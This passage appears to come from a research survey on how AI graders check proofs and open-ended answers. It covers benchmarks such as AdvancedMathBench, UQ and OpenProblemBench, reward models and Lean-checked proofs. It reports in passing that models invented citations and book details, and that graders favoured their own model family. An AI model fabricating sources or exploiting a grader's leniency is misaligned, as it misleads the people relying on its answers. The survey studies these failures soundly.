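*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison, using labels that come mostly from other models. Three models judged each proof a total of five times, and Yang and colleagues kept it only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from 30 batches of proofs and rejected 12 batches. The checking took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labelling everything by hand. The final training set had 20,904 examples.

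Training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter grader from 70.8% to 75.7% on an outside collection of proofs with human labels, and from 59.3% to 67.5% on ProofBench. Part of the ProofBench gain may come from familiarity with the problems, since both the training data and ProofBench include recent USAMO and Putnam problems. Requiring unanimous verdicts removes the proofs that are hardest to judge, so the grader rarely trains on them.

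### Finding errors in advanced proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. Experts had read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from errors that a small correction would fix. The graders saw only the problem and the proof. They decided whether the proof was valid and explained why, and another model compared their explanations with the experts' notes.

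| Grader | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Even the best graders correctly explained the error in only slightly more than half of the invalid proofs. But Kong and colleagues had selected proofs on which one model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, gave conflicting verdicts when it graded them repeatedly, so ordinary proofs should be easier to grade. Stronger models have also appeared since the test in July 2026. On the olympiad proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 85.4% without a reference.

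Kong and colleagues compared 11 models as provers and graders on the same 31 doctoral-level problems. The better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but also tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). When GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof in the full test, the reason was nearly always excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a real gap.

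This doesn't fit the re-solving model of Chen and colleagues, in which a grader that solves more problems also accepts more right answers. It makes more sense if graders check the steps of a proof and stronger models judge each step more strictly.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own grader from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, using about 2,000 expert annotations, and tested it on 94 proofs not used in training. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, except that the reward for verdict and reasons replaces the reward for the verdict alone. The score is F1, computed from the two percentages.

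| Stage | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More expert annotations | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Added valid proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Accept only if all eight checks accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs. The largest improvement came from rebalancing the training data. Experts had mostly annotated difficult proofs, many of which were wrong, and the grader had learned to reject too often. Kong and colleagues therefore had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, which added about 1,200 valid examples. With only 94 test proofs, the smaller differences may be noise. The test proofs were not in the training data, but other proofs of the same problems may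 have been, so the result is better evidence of transfer to new proofs than to new problems.

The rule in the last row, from *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* by Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), is to reject a proof as soon as any one check finds an error. Majority voting over repeated checks barely helps, because most checks miss the same subtle error and outvote the one that finds it. In their best version, the grader reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, this raised the share of invalid proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

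Huang and colleagues then read some of the proofs that human annotators had marked valid but the graders had rejected. For Gemini 3 Pro, 8 of 10 contained a critical error that the annotators had missed. For GPT-5, 9 of 20 did, and another 9 had minor errors. A smaller Qwen model's objections were groundless in 18 of 20 cases. Expert marks are therefore an imperfect answer key too, and a test that relies on them can count a strong grader's correct rejections as mistakes.

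## UQ: screening answers to questions nobody has solved

Every proof problem in the grading tests so far had a known solution. In the UQ project, Nie, Liu and colleagues chose a grader using questions with answer keys and then used it on questions nobody had answered.

UQ did not train its grader. It used existing models, mainly OpenAI's o3, and compared 43 combinations of prompts and rules for combining verdicts on questions with answer keys. This is a very weak way of learning from a key, since picking one option out of 43 conveys less than six bits of information. UQ therefore tests how well a procedure selected with keys works without them. It can't show whether a grader trained on keyed questions would learn something that carries over to questions without keys, although o3 itself presumably trained on many keyed questions.

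### Choosing 500 questions from three million

The questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Nie and colleagues started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 of its sites and removed 99% of them with simple rules. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers at all, and have enough views and votes. They also dropped questions with "why" in the title, because these are often open-ended.

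GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, then tried to answer each of the remaining 33,916 questions, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, assessed the question and the attempt. A question passed if o4-mini estimated that the attempt had at most a 40% chance of being right and that experts had at most a 70% chance of solving the question. It also had to be well defined, solvable in principle and objective. People chose the final 500 from the 7,685 questions that passed. On the larger sites, they mostly took the questions with the most votes.

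About 70% of the 500 questions are in mathematics or theoretical computer science. One asks whether the plane can be divided into two measurable sets so that every disc of radius 1 has half its area in each. A history question asks when and where the first overland road from Sweden to Finland was built. Another 35 questions come from the science fiction and fantasy site, where people often want the title of a story they half remember.

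Only some of these questions are unsolved in the strict sense. The division into discs was an open research problem, but the title of a story is already known to some people, and the person asking just hasn't met anyone who recognises the plot. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have gone unanswered for lack of attention. They solved one of the 500 while analysing the answers, and a Stack Exchange user solved another.

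### Three stages and nine verdicts

The grader, which Nie and colleagues call a validator, puts each answer through three stages:

1. It infers from the answer what the question must have been, and compares that with the real question. This catches answers that miss the point.
2. It looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

In each stage, o3 gives a verdict and then reconsiders it twice. The answer moves on only if all three verdicts are favourable, so an accepted answer has received nine favourable verdicts.

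The correctness prompt reprinted in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) instructs the grader to work out its own full or partial solution before comparing it with the answer. The re-solving model of Chen and colleagues implies that this helps little when the grader can't solve the question. The prompt also rules out answers that are partial or merely state that the problem is open.

The second stage can find an error even when nobody knows the right conclusion. In one case, o3 answered a question about whether a certain quantity varies continuously. Its proof assumed that every bounded continuous function can be approximated uniformly by functions that are zero outside a compact set. When o3 graded this proof, it objected that the assumption fails for the constant function 1 on the real line. Each approximating function is zero far enough out, so it is off by 1 there. A human reviewer agreed.

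Asked about the Swedish road, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that a route around the northern end of the Gulf of Bothnia existed by the 18th century. This answer passed the first two stages but failed the third because it gave no definite date.

### Tests on Humanity's Last Exam

Nie and colleagues compared graders on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions written by experts, as a stand-in for unsolved questions. They sampled 500 questions that were not multiple-choice and hid the answers from the graders.

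The model o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly, but about 65% of its verdicts on other models' answers were right. As models got stronger, their verdicts also improved faster than their answers. Nie and colleagues were encouraged by these results, which they take as support for the idea that checking a hard answer is easier than producing one.

The two percentages are hard to compare, though, because random guessing gets half of the verdicts right but almost none of the exam questions. In the main comparison of graders, only 13% of the answers were right, so a grader that rejected every answer would have been 87% accurate, which is higher than any of the 43 combinations scored.

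A more informative measure is how much more often a grader accepts right answers than wrong ones. The table shows six of the combinations. The share of wrong answers accepted is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Nie and colleagues report.

| Grader | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, asked once with a plain prompt | 78 | 45 | 21 |
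| o3, asked once with the correctness prompt | 50 | 26 | 22 |
| o3, five separate correctness verdicts, all favourable | 14 | 6 | 26 |
| o3, three stages | 34 | 11 | 31 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 25 | 6 | 40 |
| o3-mini, three stages | 94 | 74 | 16 |

The stricter o3 graders had higher precision but rejected most of the right answers. Even at the best precision, 40%, three out of five accepted answers were wrong. That figure comes from just 40 accepted answers, 16 of them right, and is the highest of 43 results on largely the same answers, so the true precision may well be lower. Stricter grading didn't always raise precision. When o3 gave five verdicts at each stage instead of three, its precision fell to 26% and its recall to 25%.

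As with proofs, repeated checks tended to make the same mistakes. If o3's five verdicts had been independent, it would have accepted about 3% of the right answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. The actual ratio was 2.4 to 1. Requiring Gemini to agree as well helped more, but adding weaker models could make screening worse. A majority vote of five models had a precision of only 18%.

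Nie and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the three stages with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose accuracy rose from 21.6% to 73.2% and whose precision rose from 13% to 20%. Most of this gain seems to come from Claude going from accepting nearly every answer to rejecting nearly every answer. The reported figures imply that with three stages it accepted 16% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones, which is barely better than chance. They also imply that about 18% of the answers in that run were right, so accepting answers at random would have given about that precision.

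### Family bias and unstable rankings

When graders were given simple prompts, Gemini also overrated its own answers, OpenAI's reasoning models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated every model's. The three-stage o3 grader largely removed this bias on HLE.

Nie and colleagues then used each grader to rank the five models that had answered the questions, based on how many of each model's answers the grader accepted. Four of the five models ranked first under at least one grader, and only the three-stage o3 grader produced the same ranking as the answer key.

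A little algebra shows why rankings by acceptance are so fragile. With p, R and F again standing for the share of right answers, recall and the false acceptance rate, the share of a model's answers that the grader accepts is

$$pR+(1-p)F = F+p(R-F).$$

If the grader accepts 34% of right answers (R) and 11% of wrong ones (F), it accepts 13.3% of the answers from a model that gets 10% of questions right. A model that gets none right would rank higher if its wrong answers were convincing enough for the grader to accept 14% of them.

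### From the exam to Stack Exchange

To test whether results on HLE carry over, Nie and colleagues ran the same graders, without further tuning, on 30 Stack Exchange questions that had known answers and met the same selection criteria. The accuracies and the gaps between validating and answering looked much the same as on HLE.

This is useful evidence of transfer from an exam to questions that people ask on websites, but it comes from only 30 questions. With one answer to each, an accuracy of 65% would be uncertain by about 17 points either way. These are also hidden-key questions with public answers, so a grader may have seen some of them in training. Nie and colleagues also used the 30 questions to help design the graders, so the test is less independent.

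UQ also reports a small check of the grader on unsolved questions. Four models each answered 25 questions, and human reviewers compared their own verdicts with the grader's. They agreed on 98 of the 100 answers. However, the reviewers considered only one answer correct, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with them on 99. The reviewers also rated the grader's reasoning as accurate for at least 96% of the answers from three of the models, but for only 76% of those from Gemini, the one model with any accepted answers.

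### Ten correct answers

Eight models then answered all 500 questions, and the three-stage o3 grader accepted at least one answer to 144 of them. Experts, or the people who had asked the questions, checked answers to 91 of the 144 and found correct ones for 10. Six of the 10 questions were in mathematics, with one each in physics, statistics, programming and the history of computing. The grader also accepted four answers to a selection of 25 especially popular questions from the 500, and the three that people checked were all wrong.

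The physics question concerned a planet in the film *Interstellar* that orbits close to a black hole. According to a calculation in an article, background radiation would heat the planet to about 890°C, and the question was how to make such an estimate. o4-mini set out the calculation step by step using general relativity. The answer was helpful but applied known methods, which shows that a question can go unanswered for years even when experts already know enough to answer it.

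The grader accepted 193 individual answers. People checked 106 of them and found 11 correct: 7 of the 85 from OpenAI models and 4 of the 21 from other companies' models. We would expect the lower rate for OpenAI models if o3 still favoured their answers on unsolved questions, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

Invented citations were a common failure. o3-pro answered a question about connecting computability theory with category theory and cited a 1994 article in the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society* that does not exist. The grader could not search the web, and a made-up citation can look like a real one. The human reviewer rejected the answer because of this citation and did not comment on whether the mathematics was right.

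Two other accepted answers amounted to "nobody knows". One of them, by o3, opened with those words in response to a question about whether a standard search method is always fast on a certain class of logical formulas. It received nine favourable verdicts, although the correctness prompt excludes such answers. It may be true that nobody knows, which would explain why a search for factual errors found none. Scientific American reports that basic models still respond to unsolved mathematics problems by calling them too hard or by inventing solutions and citations.

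Some of the rejected answers were useful. One person wanted to identify a story about a man who wakes from suspended animation to find that society has collapsed. o3-pro suggested Wilson Tucker's novel *The Year of the Quiet Sun*. The person thought this was probably the book, and later accepted a human answer that named it and cited o3-pro's answer. But o3-pro had invented details about the book's length and publication, so its answer counts as incorrect. More lenient reviewers would have counted more than ten answers as correct.

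### The same grader on a harder set of questions

The three-stage o3 grader had 31% precision on HLE, but only about 10% of the checked answers to the UQ questions were right. As in the earlier example of an easy and a hard source of answers, this difference could arise without any change in the grader.

Suppose the grader accepts 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, as it did on HLE, and grades 1,000 answers. If 13% are right, it accepts about 45 right answers and 99 wrong ones, for a precision of 31%. If 4% are right, it accepts about 14 right answers and 109 wrong ones, for a precision of 11%. An expert would have to read about three accepted answers to find a right one in the first case, and about nine in the second.

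This calculation shows that rarer right answers could explain the fall, but we don't know that they do, because the checked answers were not a random sample. Nie and colleagues point out that wrong answers are over-represented among them, since it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Precision would be 51% if all 87 unchecked answers were right and 6% if none were. It would have stayed at 31% only if more than half of the unchecked answers were right, which seems unlikely when only a tenth of the checked ones were.

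The grader's error rates must also have changed. If it had accepted 11% of wrong answers to the UQ questions, it would have accepted more than 400 of the 4,000 answers, but it accepted only 193. Many answers to open problems are probably easy to reject because they are partial or have acknowledged gaps.

If the checked answers were typical of the accepted ones and recall was still 34%, then roughly 1.5% of all the answers were right, and the grader accepted roughly 4.4% of the wrong ones. On these assumptions, it accepted wrong answers less than half as often as on HLE, but its precision fell because right answers were about a ninth as common. Nobody systematically checked the answers the grader rejected, so the recall figure is a guess.

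### More answers than people can check

In June 2026, the leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page still listed 10 questions solved by models. It had entries for nine models, none from the current generation. GPT-5, the OpenAI model released in August 2025, had the most accepted answers, 88 out of 500, but no verified solutions. K2-Think, a model from a university in Abu Dhabi, had no accepted answers.

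The zero for GPT-5 may only mean that nobody has checked its answers. UQ labels accepted answers as verified, failed or in need of human verification, and some answers that DeepSeek R1 gave in August 2025 are still labeled as needing verification. The lack of new solutions is therefore poor evidence about what newer models can do. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics. If right answers are becoming more common, the same grader's precision should rise.

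*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. It uses problems for which the decisive steps of a proposed solution can be checked. Seven models each submitted one answer per problem, and four models graded all 574 answers without a key. Every grader credited GPT-6-Astra with the most solutions, but their counts differed (15, 13, 9 and 9). All four accepted the same eight of its answers.

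The graders disagreed more about the other models. The table counts the answers that each grader judged to be complete solutions.

| Answers from | GPT-5.6-Sol as grader | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two GPT models (164 answers) | 22 | 19 | 14 | 14 |
| The five other models (410 answers) | 8 | 26 | 24 | 22 |

GPT-5.6-Sol was the most generous grader towards GPT models and by far the strictest towards the rest. This could be the same family bias that Nie and colleagues found in 2025. Or GPT-5.6-Sol may be the better grader and have detected gaps in the other models' answers that the other graders missed. Without an answer key, the counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

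Li and colleagues did not have experts check the verdicts, so the error rates of all four graders are unknown, even on answers where the graders agree. They recommend that experts read a sample of the answers, including some that every grader rejected, without seeing the verdicts.

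## Research-level mathematics: ranking solutions the grader could not produce

OpenProblemBench had no answer key to settle which of its graders was right. *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, by Guijin Son and colleagues, uses questions with a hidden answer key, and they are much harder than those in most such tests. University mathematicians wrote 70 original problems in fields such as representation theory, algebraic geometry and homotopy theory, along with 122 variants, and a solution to each problem and variant. Each original problem also has nine solutions written by models, four right and five wrong. Reviewers checked the final answer and derivation of each model solution, and the graders did not see the results.

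GPT-5 solved 36% of these problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 47%. About half were not solved by any model in that test. The correct solutions to those problems presumably came from GPT-5 Pro and Gemini DeepThink, which could search the web and run code.

### Reward models that preferred wrong solutions

Each grader gives every solution a score. AUC is again the chance that a right solution scores higher than a wrong one, now expressed as a percentage, so guessing gives 50. Acc@1 is the percentage of problems on which the top-scoring solution is right. Guessing would give 44 or 50, depending on whether the expert's own solution is among the candidates.

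| Grader | Type | AUC | Acc@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-72B-RM | Mathematics reward model | 20.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | Mathematics reward model | 34.1 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B | Generative reward model | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B | Generative reward model | 67.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Prompted general model | 65.8 | 61.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompted general model | 69.0 | 72.1 |
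| Qwen3-235B | Prompted general model | 69.5 | 62.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompted general model | 71.4 | 67.2 |

The general models are prompted to work on the problem themselves, criticise the solution and score it from 1 to 10. Generative reward models also write a critique, but are specially trained to do so. The two mathematics reward models return only a number.

An AUC of 20.8 means that AceMath scored the wrong solution higher in about 79% of pairs. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 79.2, well above that of any prompted model. So AceMath's scores do carry information about which solutions are right, but lower scores tend to go with the right ones.

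Limited compute doesn't explain the reward models' low scores. Son and colleagues attribute the scores to it because the reward models read each solution once, while the other graders had 64 runs. But a reward model gives the same score however often it reads a solution, and a grader that only lacked compute should score near 50. Chance doesn't explain the low scores either, because random rankings of this many problems would nearly always average within about 5 points of 50.

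### How the answer keys got in

Both reward models learned from answer keys. For the Qwen model, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, explain, the training set had 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems, with six solutions to each. A solution counted as right if its final answer was right, whatever its reasoning. Problems where all six were right or all six wrong were no use and dropped out. Training then made this quantity small for every pair of a right solution y⁺ and a wrong solution y⁻ to the same problem x:

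$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here r is the reward model's score. The loss is 0.13 if the right solution scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the model learns to rank solutions and its scores have no fixed zero.

*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the same loss but a weaker answer key. For about 350,000 problems, the researchers used answers written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the reference and compared them with solutions from 14 other models. A program that compares final answers sometimes rejects a right one because of its format. To avoid such cases, the researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B score the solutions, then drew right examples from the highest-scoring ones and wrong examples from the lowest-scoring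 ones.

That filter may be why AceMath ended up further below chance than the Qwen model. AceMath was trained mostly on cases where the Qwen model already agreed with the key, so if the Qwen model rated a certain style of solution highly, AceMath's training examples in that style would have been mainly right answers. On a smaller version of AceMath, the filter improved results on ordinary mathematics tests by only 0.3 points.

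Both models work on those ordinary tests. Liu and colleagues had graders pick one of eight solutions to problems from seven sets, from school arithmetic to olympiads. AceMath's picks were right 69.5% of the time and the Qwen model's 68.5%, compared with 65.0% for a majority vote and 77.2% for a perfect grader. Training with keys therefore produced useful graders for problems like those in the training data, but these graders failed badly on research-level problems.

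### Was it the keys?

The reward models differ from the prompted models in several ways besides being trained with answer keys, so the comparison doesn't establish that this training makes a grader worse at judging research mathematics.

The two reward models are older than the prompted models. Both were built from Qwen2.5-Math, from 2024, and the two solvers built on the same base solve about half of the problems in OlympiadBench. The prompted models date from 2025 and can reason for up to 16,000 tokens before giving a score. A grader that is merely weak should have an AUC of 50, but shared mistakes can push the AUC lower. Two of the general graders that Chen and colleagues tested on research mathematics also fell far below chance, even though nobody had trained them as reward models. Liu and colleagues found that extra training data improved larger reward models on college and olympiad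 problems but hardly helped small ones.

The models may also have scored the experts' solutions low because their style was unfamiliar. These solutions are often terse. One answers a question about a space of planes by equating the number with a count of symmetric plane partitions, citing two works and quoting a product formula. AceMath never scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one, and the Qwen model did so for under 2% of problems. But a general bias against human writing can't be the cause, because on RewardBench, where each pair has a human-written right solution and a wrong one by GPT-4, AceMath chose correctly 97% of the time and the Qwen model 96%. Those are school competition problems, though, with short solutions of a familiar type. On another test, with one right solution rewritten by GPT-4 and nine wrong ones, both models' accuracy fell to about 69% (guessing gives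 10%).

If the AUC figures include the expert's solutions, those solutions could explain part of why the AUCs are so low. If the expert's solution scored below every wrong one on every problem, removing it would raise the Qwen model's AUC to about 43, which is not far from chance, but AceMath's only to about 26.

The length of the solutions may also matter. The Qwen2.5-Math models trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and Son and colleagues had to stretch the reward models' position encoding to fit longer solutions. They also state in their judging prompt that a solution "does not explicitly state a final answer". If they removed the final answers for all graders, the reward models had to grade solutions without the final answers that their training examples had always contained.

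All this might lead a reward model to rank wrong solutions above right ones. On the hardest problems, right solutions must come mostly from the strongest models, while wrong ones can come from any model. A weaker model's wrong solution may look more like the textbook exercises the reward models trained on. This is a guess, and testing it would require breaking down the scores by the model that wrote each solution.

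The generative reward models use a template that takes two responses, so Son and colleagues supplied the candidate as the first and a fixed dummy text as the second, then used only the first response's helpfulness score. That score measures helpfulness rather than correctness, and the dummy text may have made the graders less accurate. Even so, Qwen3-Nemotron-235B scored 67.9, close to the 69.5 of the prompted Qwen3-235B, on which it appears to be built. This suggests that the underlying model matters more than reward-model training.

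A simple experiment that is still missing would prompt Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct to judge the same solutions and compare its score with that of the reward model from the same family. If it also scored 35, training with answer keys would not be to blame for the reward model's result. Until someone runs that experiment, the safe reading is that hundreds of thousands of problems with answer keys did not give these two models a skill that carries over to research mathematics.

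### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

Son and colleagues propose a method that never asks a model whether a solution is right. It tests whether the solution helps with related questions that do have keys, much as RefCritic rewarded a critique for the revisions it led to:

1. A solver model receives the original problem and one candidate solution.
2. With these in view as a worked example, it attempts a related question.
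3. A program compares its answer with the key to the related question.
4. After many attempts, the share of right answers becomes the candidate's score.

They call this score consequence-based utility. Let Q be the original problem, C the candidate solution and N the set of related questions Q\*. Then

$$U(C)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{Q^*\in N}\Pr\big(\text{solver answers } Q^* \text{ correctly}\mid Q, C\big).$$

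If the solver answers one related question 75% of the time and another 25% of the time, the candidate scores 0.5.

One of the problems concerns D₈, a Coxeter group, which is a group built from reflections, like the symmetries of the patterns in a kaleidoscope. The task is to add up certain special elements of an algebra constructed from D₈, square the sum, and find the total of the coefficients in the result. The sum acts like the number 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and the answer is the number of special elements. This equals the number of "left cells", classes into which the group divides, and D₈ has 11,504 of them.

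One wrong solution in the set spots the trick but then counts the basic building blocks of the group's matrix representations instead of what the question asks for, and answers 170. A grader that doesn't know the theory well could easily accept it, since most of the argument is right and the last step sounds plausible.

One related question replaces D₈ with another group, E₇. A solver that has read the right solution will try to count the left cells of E₇, while one that has read the wrong solution will probably count representations and get the wrong answer. Even with the right solution, the solver has to know or work out how many left cells E₇ has, because the D₈ solution doesn't contain that number.

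With the same models and the same number of runs, the method beat prompted judging on all three of these measures:

| Model | AUC, judging → utility | Acc@1, judging → utility | Expert's solution beats the average wrong one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.4 → 79.6 | 67.2 → 76.3 | 48.6 → 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.0 → 79.2 | 72.1 → 74.6 | 52.9 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.8 → 76.2 | 61.3 → 75.8 | 47.1 → 85.7 |
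| Qwen3-235B | 69.5 → 71.4 | 62.6 → 73.4 | 67.1 → 81.4 |

The gains are largest in the last column. A terse solution can look incomplete to a grader even when a solver could learn from it which method to use.

The method is also much harder on wrong solutions. As a judge, Qwen3-235B gave above-average scores to 90% of the models' right solutions and 53% of the wrong ones. Under the utility score, 52% of the right ones were above average, and across all four models only 8% to 14% of the wrong ones were. Suppose we accept every above-average solution and these rates hold in a pile where 2% of solutions are right. An expert would read about 30 accepted solutions for each right one with the judge, and between 9 and 14 with the utility score. (The rates would shift somewhat, since the average depends on the pile.)

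Son and colleagues looked at 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B overrated as a judge but that received low utility scores. Many were polished arguments with something missing, like the competition proofs that o3 overmarked. Of the 112, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need, and 69% contained faulty reasoning. The new method succeeded on all of these solutions, so they don't show how it fails. It should fail on a solution with a sound method and an arithmetic slip, because that solution would still help the solver, and on a correct solution that uses a trick specific to one problem. A judge can catch the arithmetic slip, so the two methods should work well together. For Qwen3-235B, a simple classifier that used both scores labelled 79.7% of solutions correctly, compared with 66.7% from the judge's score alone and 72.7% from utility alone.

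### Someone has to write the related questions

The new method still needs answer keys, but for related questions rather than the original ones. Mathematicians received about $600 for each set of a problem, its variants and their solutions. A cheaper version had Gemini 3 Pro write the related questions and kept those for which three strong models agreed on the answer. With GPT-OSS-20B on graduate-level problems, this version raised the AUC from 48.8 to 69.8. But models also produced the labels for this test, so it's weaker evidence than the test with experts.

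The related questions must also have the right difficulty. If the solver can answer them without help, or can't answer them even with it, every candidate gets about the same score. On a set of contest problems, which GPT-OSS-20B often solved unaided, utility did worse than judging (64.0 against 69.1).

Unsolved questions pose a more basic difficulty. The mathematicians had instructions to write variants that become straightforward once someone understands the original problem, which they could do because they knew its solution. Nobody knows which questions will become straightforward once we know how many colours the plane needs, and the most obvious variant, colouring three-dimensional space, is also unsolved. Son and colleagues leave open problems to future work.

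### Computer-checked proofs

A proof checker needs neither an answer key nor related questions. In Lean, every step must follow from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, and a small program tests each step. This check doesn't require solving the problem or depend on how convincing the argument seems, so it works on long and novel proofs too. Several of the largest results of 2026 came with proofs in this form. One is OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in that result.

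Another concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof, formalised in Lean, that it is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the written proof runs to 111 pages and relies on other new manuscripts, but the formal statement is short and readable. It defines which operations a program may use, how much each one adds to the step count and what the exponent means. A tool called Comparator tests whether the formal proof establishes exactly that statement from Lean's three standard axioms.

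People still have to compare the formal statement with the one they care about. Here the formal version leaves out division, which the written theorem allows. Maier notes that this makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over infinite fields can do without division. Lean didn't check that result, so a human reader (or a well-read model) has to know it. The written paper also gives the minimum number of multiplications and divisions that any method needs for each size of table, and the formal proof doesn't cover that bound.

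Outsiders can repeat the mechanical part without understanding the argument. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding OpenAI's Lean files and running them through two separate checkers, both of which accepted them. Mathematicians have worked through the easier half of the result, the faster method of matrix multiplication, by hand. Several have found their own proofs of it, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out the method in full in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. OpenAI's record without Lean is less reassuring, since in October it withdrew three unformalised manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error.

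The gap between the formal statement and the intended one was wider for quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the theory exists mathematically in four dimensions, the first part of a problem with a $1 million prize. Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* that only five physicists could read the proof at first. They concentrated on the Lean version. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as checking that its definitions and statements match the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the physicists had affirmed the Lean version by 12 November, while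 the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

Their reading turned out to be necessary. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues write that the computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered was true but a bit too weak, because it did not establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, an omission that a proof checker would not detect.

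Checking a proof also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Another of OpenAI's proofs started from work by Henry Yuen, who writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof is presumably correct, given the Lean version, but will take time to digest. Yuen found OpenAI's account of the reasoning "interesting but opaque", with a leap of intuition at the crucial step.

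## Open-ended requests: questions with many acceptable answers

Lean can't check answers to a request such as "Could you recommend some affordable accommodations in Hong Kong?" A grader could check parts of an answer, such as whether a hostel exists, but two error-free answers can still differ a lot in usefulness. It's unclear whether practice at finding errors helps a grader choose between them.

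In the S2J experiment, training on mathematics alone made the grader agree less often with human preferences. Several other projects report or assume the opposite.

### Training on code and testing on chat

The most encouraging figures come from Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*. They trained a reward model on pairs of programs written for competition problems. In 52,574 pairs, one program passed every test and the other failed at least one. They added pairs in which the worse program was a solution to a different problem. The model's score rose from 80.6 to 83.0 on the chat part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

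The 80.6 is the score of the model they started from, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. This is a general-purpose reward model that had already learned from a large collection of preferences between answers. Training on code therefore improved an existing judge of chat and didn't create one. The improvement does appear at all three sizes that Zhu and colleagues tried:

| Size | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Hard comparisons | Easy comparisons |
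|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 69.6 → 74.4 | 71.4 → 74.7 | 72.3 → 73.1 | 54.5 → 61.5 | 92.8 → 91.7 |
| 4 billion | 78.2 → 80.4 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 64.4 → 69.2 | 92.1 → 92.9 |
| 8 billion | 80.6 → 83.0 | 75.0 → 79.9 | 73.6 → 76.9 | 67.0 → 71.8 | 91.8 → 92.5 |

The hard comparisons, which cover all subjects, pair a plainly presented good answer with an elaborately presented bad one. The easy comparisons do the reverse. Nearly all of the gain is on comparisons where presentation doesn't indicate the better answer, so the code training may have taught the model to give presentation less weight. This is plausible because both programs in a pair usually came from the same model at a similar stage of training, so their style would seldom have shown which one passed the tests.

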